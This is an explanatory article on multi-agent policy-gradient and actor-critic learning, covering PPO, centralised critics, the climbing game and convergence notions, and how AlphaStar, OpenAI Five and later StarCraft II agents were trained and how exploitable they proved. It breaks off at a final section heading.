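# Multi-agent policy-gradient and actor-critic learning in complex games: practical success and missing theory

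## What does it mean for several learning agents to converge?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Its best-known successes came in video games. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached professional strength in StarCraft II, a real-time war game, and OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a battle between two teams of five. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) credit both results largely to on-policy algorithms, which learn from fresh play by the current policy and belong to the policy-gradient and actor-critic family. No theorem predicts that such methods should do well in games like these. The classic proofs behind them concern a single learner in an environment with fixed rules, but when several agents learn together, each agent's environment changes as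 the others learn. The same methods can fail even in a game small enough to check by hand, with two players who share a goal and have three actions each.

### One learner in a fixed world

At each step an agent finds itself in a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a number, the reward; the environment then moves to a next state $s'$. The agent's policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. In the systems that matter here, a neural network with parameters $\theta$ computes those probabilities. The return is the sum of rewards from time $t$ onwards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

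$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if it takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ from then on. The difference between them is the advantage,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

which is positive when the action does better than the policy's own average in that state.

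A policy-gradient method changes $\theta$ in the direction that raises $J(\theta)$, the expected return from the start of the game. Up to a constant factor, that direction is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \propto \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\; A^{\pi}(s,a)\right],$$

where the expectation runs over the states and actions that come up when the agent plays its current policy. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the change in parameters that makes action $a$ more likely. Multiplying by the advantage makes good actions likelier and bad ones rarer, in proportion to how good or bad they were. Nothing in the formula requires the agent to know the rules of the game, because it can estimate the expectation by playing.

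The agent does not know the true advantage, though. The oldest method, REINFORCE, uses the observed return in its place, and that is very noisy: a game won by luck strengthens every action in it. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes the usual remedy. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the expected gradient unchanged and cuts the noise, and a learned estimate of the state's value, $\hat V(s)$, is a common choice. Actor-critic methods lean on that estimate further. The critic $\hat V$ stands in for the whole remainder of the game, so that one step of play is enough to estimate the advantage:

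$$\delta = r + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat V(s).$$

If the critic rates the current state at 9 and the next state at 10, and the action earns a reward of 1, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ the estimate is $1 + 9.9 - 9 = 1.9$. The action went better than expected, so the policy (the "actor") becomes more likely to choose it.

### PPO and its clipped objective

A gradient is reliable only for small steps. Fresh play is expensive, so engineers would like to take many steps on each batch of it, but Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that doing so with the plain objective often produces destructively large changes of policy. An earlier method, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), dealt with this by capping how far the new policy may move from the old one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference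 between two probability distributions. Within that cap, the trust region, the estimate of improvement stays accurate. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, aims at the same effect with much simpler machinery. It tracks the ratio between an action's probability under the new policy, whose parameters $\theta$ are being adjusted, and its probability under the old one,

$$\rho_t = \pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t) \,/\, \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t),$$

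and maximises

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\right)\right],$$

where $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage, $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer end of it.

Suppose the old policy chose an action with probability 0.40 and the estimated advantage was $+2$. Raising the probability to 0.48 makes the ratio 1.2 and the objective 2.4. Raising it to 0.52 makes the ratio 1.3 and the unclipped term 2.6, but the clipped term is still 2.4, and the objective is the smaller of the two. The objective is therefore flat above 0.48, and this sample no longer changes the policy. Now suppose the advantage is $-2$ and other samples in the batch have raised the probability to 0.52. The unclipped term is $-2.6$ and the clipped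 term is $-2.4$, so the objective is $-2.6$, and its gradient lowers the probability. Clipping thus removes a sample's gradient once the policy has moved far enough in a direction that looks good, but keeps the gradient that reverses a move in a direction that looks bad. Many samples together can still move a ratio outside the clipping interval.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, each with a single learner. They scaled the scores so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $-0.39$ with neither clipping nor a penalty.

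### Games, hidden information and training with extra information

A Markov game extends the single-agent setting to $N$ agents. In state $s$, every agent $i$ picks an action $a_i$ at the same time. The joint action $(a_1,\dots,a_N)$ determines the probabilities of the next state, $P(s'\mid s, a_1,\dots,a_N)$, and a reward $r_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$ for each agent. The game is zero-sum if one agent's gain is always the other's loss, and it is a team game if all agents receive the same reward. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, not on the time or the history.

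In most complex games, the agents cannot see the full state. The standard model for teams is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which all agents share one reward and each agent $i$ receives only its own observation $o_i$ of the state. The policy of agent $i$ therefore maps its private history of observations and actions to a next action. The number of possible policies grows quickly. By the counting rule that Amato gives, two agents with two actions and two possible observations each, playing for four steps, have $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ deterministic policies each and more than a billion joint policies.

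Training usually happens in a simulator that holds the full state of the game. The critic is used only during training, so its input can include information that no agent will see in play, even though each agent must act on private information. This arrangement is called centralised training with decentralised execution. The two most common team versions of PPO differ in what the critic receives. Yu and colleagues use the name MAPPO when the critic receives global information and IPPO, for independent PPO, when it receives only what the agent itself observes. AlphaStar fits neither description, because a single network controls all of its units.

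Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) proved in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a better-informed critic does not, in expectation, teach better teamwork. If both critics are accurate, one that takes in every agent's history gives each agent the same expected gradient as a local one, with variance at least as large. Each agent must choose without knowing what its teammates have seen or will do, so its update has to average over those possibilities, either inside a local critic or later, over samples from a central one. A critic that takes in only the true state, which is common practice, is worse in theory. When agents see just part of that state, such a critic can bias the gradient, and then the usual convergence argument no longer applies. The assumption that critics are accurate matters because a central critic may be easier to learn.

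### Why other learners remove the guarantees

Convergence theory for a single agent is fairly well developed. *Bridging MARL to SARL* (2026) lists the main results: policy gradient converges to the best policy when the policy is a table with a separate adjustable entry for each state and action, and variants of PPO converge in tabular and linear settings. These results all assume a fixed environment.

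Take one agent in a Markov game and treat everyone else as part of the scenery. The reward it can expect for action $a_i$ is

$$\bar r_i(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\; r_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the other agents and $\pi_{-i}$ for their policies. The transition probabilities average in the same way. While $\pi_{-i}$ stays fixed, the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem and the theorems apply. Once the others learn, $\pi_{-i}$ changes, and $\bar r_i$ changes with it. The data the agent collected last week describe a problem that no longer exists. The name for this is non-stationarity, or the moving-target problem, and Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2018), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that it takes away the property on which many single-agent convergence proofs rest.

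Agents with identical interests can interfere with each other in this way too. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. Two agents each draw a number from a normal distribution with variance 1, and their shared reward is the product of the numbers. The means start at $-0.25$ and $0.25$, so the expected reward is $-0.0625$. The first agent can improve the reward by raising its mean, because the other's is positive, and the second can improve it by lowering its own. Each agent's trust region lets it move its mean by at most 1. If the first agent alone takes the full step, to 0.75, the expected reward rises to 0.1875, and the same holds for the second agent alone. If both step at once, the means become 0.75 and $-0.75$ and the expected reward falls to $-0.5625$, because each agent computed its step against the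 other's old mean.

The step size matters in this example. With steps of 0.1, the pair would have reached $-0.0225$, a small joint gain. The smaller steps produce a gain because, when all agents climb the same function, their separate gradient steps add up to one gradient step on the joint policy. *Towards Principled Unsupervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this equivalence to extend a single-agent proof to teams, assuming that every agent has access to its exact gradient. Games with conflicting interests generally have no common function to climb, and gradient learners can cycle indefinitely.

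Exploration makes convergence harder. Even if each agent in a team of ten acts randomly only 5% of the time, at least one of them is acting randomly on $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%, of all steps. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, point out that independent learners cannot always distinguish a teammate's exploration from randomness in the environment, and that in some environments this alone keeps them from learning the best policy.

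### Four things convergence can mean

Saying that a multi-agent method "converges" can mean that its policies stop changing, that they reach an equilibrium, that their average over training reaches an equilibrium, or that a team finds its best joint policy. A theorem about one of these outcomes often implies nothing about the others.

The weakest convergence claim is that learning settles, meaning that the updates shrink to nothing because the gradient is zero, or so close to zero that training ends before anything else happens. In the game of multiplied numbers, two agents whose means are both exactly 0 have zero gradient and stay there with an expected reward of 0, although raising both means together would increase the reward without limit.

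Theorists more often aim for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by changing its own policy alone. Le and Ta (2026), in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, call it the common target in the theory of multi-agent learning and state the approximate version for teams. A joint policy $\boldsymbol\pi$ is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium if, for every agent $i$ and every alternative policy $\tilde\pi_i$,

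$$J(\boldsymbol\pi) \;\ge\; J(\boldsymbol\pi_{-i}, \tilde\pi_i) - \varepsilon.$$

The condition covers only changes by one agent at a time. The two agents stuck at 0 satisfy it with $\varepsilon = 0$, because the expected product is still 0 if only one of them changes its mean.

Sometimes the policies never settle, but their average over training does. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player cycles through equal periods of playing only rock, only paper and only scissors. The average is one third each, which is the game's equilibrium, but an opponent who knew the current phase would win every round. Exploitability measures how much a best-responding opponent gains against a policy, compared with equilibrium play. With a win worth 1 and a loss $-1$, the averaged policy has exploitability 0 and every policy the player actually held has exploitability 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*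 (2026) describes a family of regret-based algorithms whose guarantee applies to the time-averaged strategy. (Regret is how much more a player would have earned with the best single fixed choice.) In games with more than two players, or with mixed interests, averages in general reach only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker condition in which no player would gain by abandoning the distribution over joint play in advance for a fixed alternative. The difference between the average and the final policy matters in practice because engineers usually deploy the last iterate, the policy held at the end of training, and averaging the weights of many neural networks does not in general average their behaviour.

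For a team, the natural goal is the joint policy with the highest expected return. This policy is always a Nash equilibrium, since no single agent can improve on the maximum, but a team game can also have many equilibria with much lower returns. Policy gradient reaches a local optimum under mild assumptions, according to Amato, but no known multi-agent learning algorithm is guaranteed to reach the global optimum under partial observability.

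Researchers have long treated the goals of multi-agent learning as separate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* quotes a 2007 list by Yoav Shoham and colleagues, who wanted a learner to settle when it plays against itself, respond optimally to opponents who do not change, reach equilibrium, secure at least its equilibrium payoff and serve the common welfare. The survey adds that no existing algorithm achieves all five in general games.

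### The climbing game

Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier published the standard small example in 1998. Two teammates each choose A, B or C without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the payoff in the cell for that pair of choices.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row plays B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row plays C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

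The best outcome is (A, A), with a payoff of 11. If both players start by choosing each action with probability one third, the row player's expected payoff is $(11-30+0)/3 = -19/3$ for A, $(-30+7+6)/3 = -17/3$ for B and $5/3$ for C. The column player's expected payoffs are $-19/3$, $-23/3$ and $11/3$. The average payoff under random play is $-31/9$, about $-3.4$, so C has a large positive advantage for both players (5.1 for row and 7.1 for column), while the other actions have negative advantages. The policy gradient therefore moves both players towards C.

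As the players choose A less often, it becomes even less attractive, because it earns a good reward only when both play it. The row player would prefer A to C only if the column player chose A more than about 61% of the time (with the rest split evenly between B and C). With random play, the column player starts by choosing A 33% of the time, and learning lowers that figure.

The joint action (C, C) has a payoff of 5 and is not an equilibrium, because the row player can get 6 by switching to B while the column player keeps playing C. Playing B against A yields $-30$, so the switch is attractive only if the column player rarely plays A (less than one time in 31, if the column player mixes only A and C). Once the row player has switched to B, the column player can raise the payoff from 6 to 7 by doing the same. The players then stay at (B, B), because any change by one player alone lowers the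 payoff, and a switch to A lowers it from 7 to $-30$. Palmer and colleagues trace this path, through (C, C) to (B, B), for learners that judge each action by its average payoff and keep playing the alternatives with a small probability.

In experiments, learning can stop even earlier. Lyu and colleagues ran actor-critic learners on the game 50 times per method, with local critics and with a centralised one, and both versions ended at (C, C). Learning had in effect settled at a point that is not an equilibrium, one step short of an equilibrium that is itself not optimal. This probably happened because, under the usual softmax rule, the gradient for an action's preference equals the action's probability times its advantage. When the row player chooses B only 1% of the time, an advantage of about 1 gives a gradient of about 0.01, compared with 1.7 for C at the start of training. The centralised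 critic could represent all nine payoffs, including the 11, but this didn't help because the row player's update for A still averaged the 11 with the $-30$ and the 0. A single controller choosing both actions found (A, A) every time.

This failure is called relative overgeneralisation. Agents settle on a poor joint action because each agent's part in it works well with whatever the others might do, while the parts of the best joint action work well only with each other. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) shows analytically that policy-gradient methods can also fail this way in games with continuous actions, because they search locally in the space of joint actions. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues observed the problem in independent PPO (IPPO) on a version of the stag hunt, a coordination task, that penalises failed attempts to cooperate.

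Learners can escape a local optimum by being optimistic, which means giving less weight to bad results that a teammate's mistakes may have caused. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) applies this idea to MAPPO. In the climbing game, the modified version reaches the reward of 11, while the baseline stays at a local optimum. But optimism can also mislead learners. Palmer and colleagues discuss a variant in which (B, B) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal chance. A learner that rates each action by the highest reward it has ever seen compares 14 with 11 and picks B, even though (B, B) averages only 7.

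## How did AlphaStar and OpenAI Five learn to beat professionals?

Policy gradient can miss the best outcome even in a game whose payoff table has nine cells. StarCraft II is far larger. A player has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, takes thousands of actions in a ten-minute game and sees only what its own units can see. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five still learned with actor-critic updates close to the ones already described. Both projects combined those updates with other components, and AlphaStar's published experiments give some idea of how much each component contributed.

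### AlphaStar's start from human play

In StarCraft II, two players each command one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. They start with a few workers, gather resources and build an army, and a player with no buildings left loses. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) explains that AlphaStar's network chooses each action one part at a time. The parts are what to do (several hundred options), which units should do it, where, and when to observe the game next. Each choice depends on the earlier ones, so the network never has to compare all $10^{26}$ combinations.

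Discovering a good strategy is harder. A policy that has learned to fight with ground units can switch to aircraft only if it constructs the right buildings, produces the aircraft and learns to use them well. This takes thousands of steps, and clumsy attempts lose games. The climbing game posed a similar problem for two teammates, because each half of the best plan was bad without the other half. In StarCraft, one player carries out the parts of the plan at different times.

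DeepMind therefore began with imitation, training the network to predict human actions in 971,000 replays from the top 22% of players, and then training it further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. Before any reinforcement learning, the network won 96% of Protoss-versus-Protoss games against the "elite" bot, the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat, and ranked above 84% of human players on the public ladder.

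Human play continued to shape the policy during reinforcement learning. The training objective penalized AlphaStar for moving its action probabilities away from those of the imitation policy, as measured by KL divergence. In some games, AlphaStar also earned extra reward for following a strategy drawn at random from the replays. A summary of that strategy, called $z$, listed the first 20 buildings and units and the totals of what the player had built by the end. The penalty and the extra reward kept the agent practising strategies that it might otherwise have dropped after a few losses.

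Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of human data in a smaller experiment, with one map, only Protoss players and $10^{10}$ steps of training. They used Elo ratings, on which a bot that never acts scores 0 and the elite bot scores 603. Without human data, the agent reached 149, below even the "very easy" bot at 418. Imitation alone reached 936. Reinforcement learning that started from the imitation policy reached 1,020, adding the KL penalty raised this to 1,400, and adding the strategy summaries raised it to 1,540. Reinforcement learning therefore added only 84 points to imitation by itself, and another 520 when the penalty and summaries kept the agent near human strategies. A longer run without human data might have done better, but in $10^{10}$ steps the policy gradient did not learn to play StarCraft well by itself.

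### The actor-critic update

AlphaStar's reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and $-1$ for a loss, with no discount. Each learning agent played 16,000 matches at once. Because the learner kept updating the policy while those matches ran, its data came from a slightly older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The basic policy gradient assumes data from the current policy, so AlphaStar had to correct for the difference.

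One of these is V-trace, which weights each sample by a clipped ratio of new to old probabilities,

$$\rho_t = \min\left(1,\; \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,/\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)\right).$$

An action that the current policy would rarely take gets little weight, and the cap at 1 keeps any one sample from getting too much. To credit an action with events many steps later, V-trace multiplies the ratios along the way. If they average 0.9, the weight after 50 steps is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005, so the later events barely affect the update. This problem is worse in StarCraft, because many actions have almost the same effect and the two policies seldom choose exactly the same one. AlphaStar therefore treated the type of action, its timing and its other parts as independent, and updated them separately.

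The critic learned by a different rule, TD($\lambda$). An estimate of a state's value can use one observed reward plus the critic's value for the next state, or two rewards plus the value of the state after that, and so on to the end of the game. TD($\lambda$) averages these estimates, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\lambda$ for each extra step. AlphaStar applied it without correcting for the age of the data, which adds some bias but reduces noise.

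Vinyals and colleagues also introduced a second policy update, the upgoing policy update or UPGO. It replaces the ordinary return with

$$G^U_t = \begin{cases} r_t + G^U_{t+1} & \text{if } Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) \ge V(s_{t+1}),\\ r_t + V(s_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and uses $\rho_t\,(G^U_t - V(s_t))$ as the weight on the gradient. The return follows the actual game for as long as the player's next action is at least as good as its average, and switches to the critic's estimate just before a bad action. Suppose the critic values four successive states at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, and the player then loses. With the final result of $-1$, the first action would get an advantage of $-1.1$. UPGO stops before the blunder that lowered the value from 0.4 to 0.1, so the first action gets $0.4 - 0.1 = 0.3$. This is a form of optimism, like the remedy for the climbing game, except that UPGO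 overlooks the player's own later mistakes instead of a teammate's.

Vinyals and colleagues compared versions of the update by training agents against a fixed set of opponents. Agents trained with V-trace alone won 49% of games. Adding TD($\lambda$) raised this to 73%, and adding UPGO raised it to 82%. The critic's input had the largest effect. During training, AlphaStar's critic also received the opponent's observations, and without them the win rate fell from 82% to 22%.

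This need not contradict the theorem that a better-informed critic does not improve the expected gradient, because that theorem concerns teammates' histories and assumes accurate critics, whereas AlphaStar had to learn its critic from noisy games. If an opponent has a hidden army, a critic without information about it will probably attribute the resulting defeat to whatever the player did beforehand.

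The opponents in these tests never learned, so the tests leave open how well the same update works when they do.

### The league

An agent that trains only against its current self can cycle through strategies. It learns strategy B to beat A, then C to beat B, and by then has forgotten how to beat A. Fictitious self-play avoids this by training a best response to an equal mixture of all past policies. In two-player zero-sum games, that mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium. But most past policies are weak, and an agent learns little from playing opponents it already beats.

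AlphaStar's version, prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), chooses difficult opponents more often. Agent $A$ meets a past player $B$ with probability

$$\frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C} f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])}, \qquad f(x) = (1-x)^p,$$

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents and a larger $p$ concentrates play on the hardest. Take three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With $p=2$ it plays them in 1%, 28% and 71% of its games. The alternative $f(x)=x(1-x)$ favours opponents of similar strength, and gives 18%, 50% and 32%. DeepMind used it for agents that were struggling.

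The league contained three kinds of learner, and all of them regularly added frozen copies of themselves as new opponents:

- Main agents, the ones meant for deployment, spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on PFSP against every past player. The remaining 15% went to main agents they could no longer beat and to past main exploiters.
- Main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents. Once they won more than 70% of games against all three main agents, or ran out of time, they left a copy in the league and restarted from the imitation policy.
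- League exploiters looked for strategies that beat everyone in the league. They restarted from the imitation policy with a 25% chance each time they added a copy.

The league had 12 learners, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of the three races. Each learner trained on 32 of Google's specialised chips for 44 days, and together they produced almost 900 frozen players.

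The convergence theorem for fictitious play doesn't cover AlphaStar's training. The theorem assumes best responses to an equal mixture of past strategies, and only the average strategy over training converges to an equilibrium. AlphaStar took approximate gradient steps against a weighted mixture, and DeepMind deployed the last iterate of each main agent.

Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in the same small setup as before, without exploiters. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

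| Opponents during training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, by PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current self, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Pure self-play is almost as strong as the mixture by Elo. With a 21-point lead, the mixture would win about 51% of games between them. But the self-play agent typically lost to at least one of its own predecessors, a weakness that an average rating can hide.

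Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The full league rated 305 points above self-play alone, which reached 1,519. This gain was substantial, but smaller than the 520 points from keeping the agent near human strategies.

### AlphaStar against human players

AlphaStar's wins over named professionals came from an early version, which beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each in December 2018. That version played one race on one map, could view the map without moving a camera, and had looser limits on its speed. Wünsch was also not playing his usual race. A prototype that used a camera later lost a game to Komincz.

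The 2019 version of AlphaStar played all three races through a camera-like view, with at most 22 actions in any five seconds. This speed limit did not seem to hurt its play. Removing the limit in the small setup lowered the agent's Elo from 1,540 to 1,392, possibly because the agent then focused on fine control of its units at the expense of strategy.

DeepMind entered the final agents anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking system. They reached ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. All three ratings fall in Grandmaster, the top league. Wünsch's rating was about 6,330. Each of AlphaStar's ratings is based on 30 games, of which it won 25 as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg.

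### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, and a game lasts about 45 minutes, with about 20,000 decisions per hero. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI Five using PPO with the usual clipping at 0.2 and no human replays.

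OpenAI Five controlled its five heroes with copies of a single network of about 159 million parameters. Teammates in Dota 2 share their view of the map, so the copies received almost the same observations, plus a signal that told each one which hero it controlled. This removed much of the difficulty of learning as a team, because no copy had to infer what its teammates could observe and all five changed together at every update. The critic was part of the same network and, unlike AlphaStar's, had no access to the opponent's view.

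Designers' knowledge took the place of replays. A win earned a reward of 5, but heroes also earned rewards for gold, experience, damage to buildings and much else that people consider good play. To keep the game zero-sum, the system subtracted the other team's average reward. A setting called team spirit, $\tau$, controlled how much teammates shared:

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho,$$

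where $\rho_i$ is hero $i$'s own reward (not the probability ratio) and $\bar\rho$ the team's average. With $\tau=0$ each hero learns from its own deeds, which gives a clearer signal. With $\tau=1$ all five want the same thing. Training raised $\tau$ from 0.3 to 1. In a small test that rewarded only the final result, the agent still learned to beat a hand-written bot, though much more slowly.

OpenAI Five trained without exploiters, playing 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The older opponents were meant to keep it from forgetting how to handle strategies that its latest version no longer used. Each old version had a score $q_i$ and was chosen with probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{q_i}$. When the current agent beat an old version, that version's score fell by $0.01/(N p_i)$, where $N$ is the number of old versions, so opponents that were no longer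 a challenge appeared less and less often.

The OpenAI Five team focused on scaling up training. Each batch held up to 2.9 million time steps, and training ran for ten months, from June 2018 to April 2019. During that time, the team changed the network or the game more than twenty times. To avoid starting over, it used a procedure it called "surgery", which copies the old network into a new one that initially behaves the same way.

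For OpenAI Five, the freshness of the data mattered as much as the quantity. In early, small-scale runs, training on data from a policy eight versions old, a delay of only a few minutes, slowed learning considerably. Using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from becoming competent. OpenAI Five worked best when it used each sample about once, even though PPO's clipping was meant to let a learner take many steps on the same data.

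OpenAI Five played a restricted version of the game with 17 of the 117 heroes, and neither team could use items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules controlled which items it bought, which abilities it improved, and the courier that delivers purchases. Before each game, a separate search program chose the heroes, using the network's estimate of the chance of winning with each line-up.

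In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, the Dota 2 world championship. It then won all 12 of the games that Berner and colleagues list from October 2018 onwards, the last two on 13 April 2019 against OG, the reigning world champions. Five days later OpenAI opened it to the public for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, losing 42 games to 29 teams. The total counts 3,140 abandoned games as wins, including some that people left before play had properly begun. Excluding all abandoned games, the win rate is 99.0%.

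### The missing measurement

Neither project measured exploitability. Estimating it would mean freezing the agent and training a new opponent solely to beat it. Even this would give only a lower bound, because a better opponent may exist.

*VGC-Bench* (2025), a study of competitive Pokémon battles, shows why wins over people can't replace testing against trained exploiters. It reports that one of its agents won games against a player who had qualified for the world championships. But when the researchers trained exploiters against their four strongest agents, each exploiter was winning about 100% of its games after three million steps.

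Vinyals and colleagues say that their ladder conditions do not directly measure AlphaStar's "susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". Opponents did not know whom they were facing, so they could not study AlphaStar and come back with a plan. One chart in the AlphaStar study is labelled as exploitability, but it compares leagues with each other, so it can show only weaknesses that some player in those leagues had already found.

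The main exploiters come closer to a real test of robustness, since each one starts afresh and trains against the main agents. Their success declined during training, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. *TStarBot-X* (2020), an attempt to rebuild AlphaStar with fewer resources, interprets the same decline as a sign that computing power was being wasted on exploiters that could no longer keep up. The decline is consistent with both explanations. Each exploiter had limited training against a target that kept improving, so its failure doesn't show that the main agents had no weaknesses.

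In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues point to published ladder games in which Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with unusual strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with defensive towers built near the enemy base. AlphaStar rarely scouted well enough to detect the attack in time.

The public games were meant to expose OpenAI Five's weaknesses, and they exposed few. Stronger evidence of weakness comes from an experiment with another purpose. To check how much surgery had hurt the agent's play, Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. After two months and with about a fifth of the computing power used for OpenAI Five, Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, the version that had beaten the world champions. A best response to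 OpenAI Five must do at least as well as Rerun. If a win is worth 1 and a loss $-1$, OpenAI Five's exploitability was therefore at least 0.96 out of a possible 1, assuming the two sides of the map are about equal. Berner and colleagues don't present the result this way, but it means that OpenAI Five was far from an equilibrium of even the restricted game.

### Later StarCraft II agents

The first successors to AlphaStar tested how much of its method was necessary. *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020) kept the imitation stage and the league but trained each agent with PPO. Its agent played only Terran and trained on the equivalent of 30 years of play, compared with 200 years for AlphaStar. It beat two top professionals 2–0 each, which suggests that V-trace and UPGO were useful but replaceable. The imitation stage also needed less data than DeepMind had used. In one comparison, 4,638 replays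 gave about the same peak win rate against the elite bot, just above 70%, as 105,034 did. The wins over professionals are weaker evidence than they appear, because the agent had no speed limit and, according to Huang and colleagues, acted much faster than people can.

Wang and colleagues report in *TStarBot-X* that they struggled to reproduce AlphaStar's imitation and league training and resorted to hand-written rules. Their training league ran for 57 days and produced 583 agents. The final agent played about as well as two human players from Master, the rank below Grandmaster, neither of whom specialised in the race it played.

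ROA-Star, a system Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses the weakness in AlphaStar's exploiters by giving them specific strategies to pursue. Some exploiters refine strategies that already work well for the main agent, and others practise strategies that the main agent executes badly. The agents also learn to predict the opponent's hidden strategy and earn a reward for scouting that improves the prediction.

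The team rebuilt AlphaStar and trained both systems for ten days on equal hardware. Each main agent then played every agent from both leagues. AlphaStar's main agent won 70% of its games on average but only 1% against its toughest opponent, while ROA-Star's won 84% on average and 44% against its toughest. The rebuilt AlphaStar had far less training than DeepMind's, so the 1% figure is not an estimate for the original. But it shows that an agent can win most of its games in StarCraft II and still lose almost every game against one particular opponent.

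Huang and colleagues also ran the repeated-play test that AlphaStar had lacked. Three professionals each played ROA-Star 20 times on one map and were encouraged to look for weaknesses. The agent led all three at first, but its win rate fell as they got to know it, and the matches ended 10–10, 12–8 and 10–10. None of the players found a strategy that won every time, but they were still improving against the agent, so 20 games may have been too few to show whether they could.

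More recent StarCraft II agents often use language models in place of a specially trained policy network. In *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025), a language model issues the game's low-level commands, which earlier work had left to scripts. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) adds a learned simulator that predicts an action's results before the agent takes it. This raised win rates against the Hard, Harder and Very Hard built-in opponents by 30%, 15% and 30%. *JEV-Star* (September 2026) combines a fast model for individual actions with GPT-6 for strategy. It reports four full-game wins over the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat, at about \$3.71 a game.

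In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents a description of StarCraft II, access to its interface and an empty file, and had them write a program that would play without a language model. Over three sessions, programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 12, 16 and 16 of 16 test games against the elite opponent. Against the strongest opponent that cheats, they won 16, 5 and 12. Huang and Xiao did not use gradient updates to train a policy on the game, and the agents had no human replays to imitate.

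None of these language-model results includes a match against a professional, and the built-in opponents are much weaker than professionals. AlphaStar's imitation policy beat the elite opponent in 96% of games, even though its ladder rating was more than 2,300 points below that of the final agents. The written programs can also fail against opponents harder than those they were developed against. Astra's best program against the cheating opponent won 59 of 60 games across all ten difficulty levels, but the programs it had developed against the elite opponent won at most one of six games at the highest level.

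## Why was the strength of simple PPO in team games a surprise?

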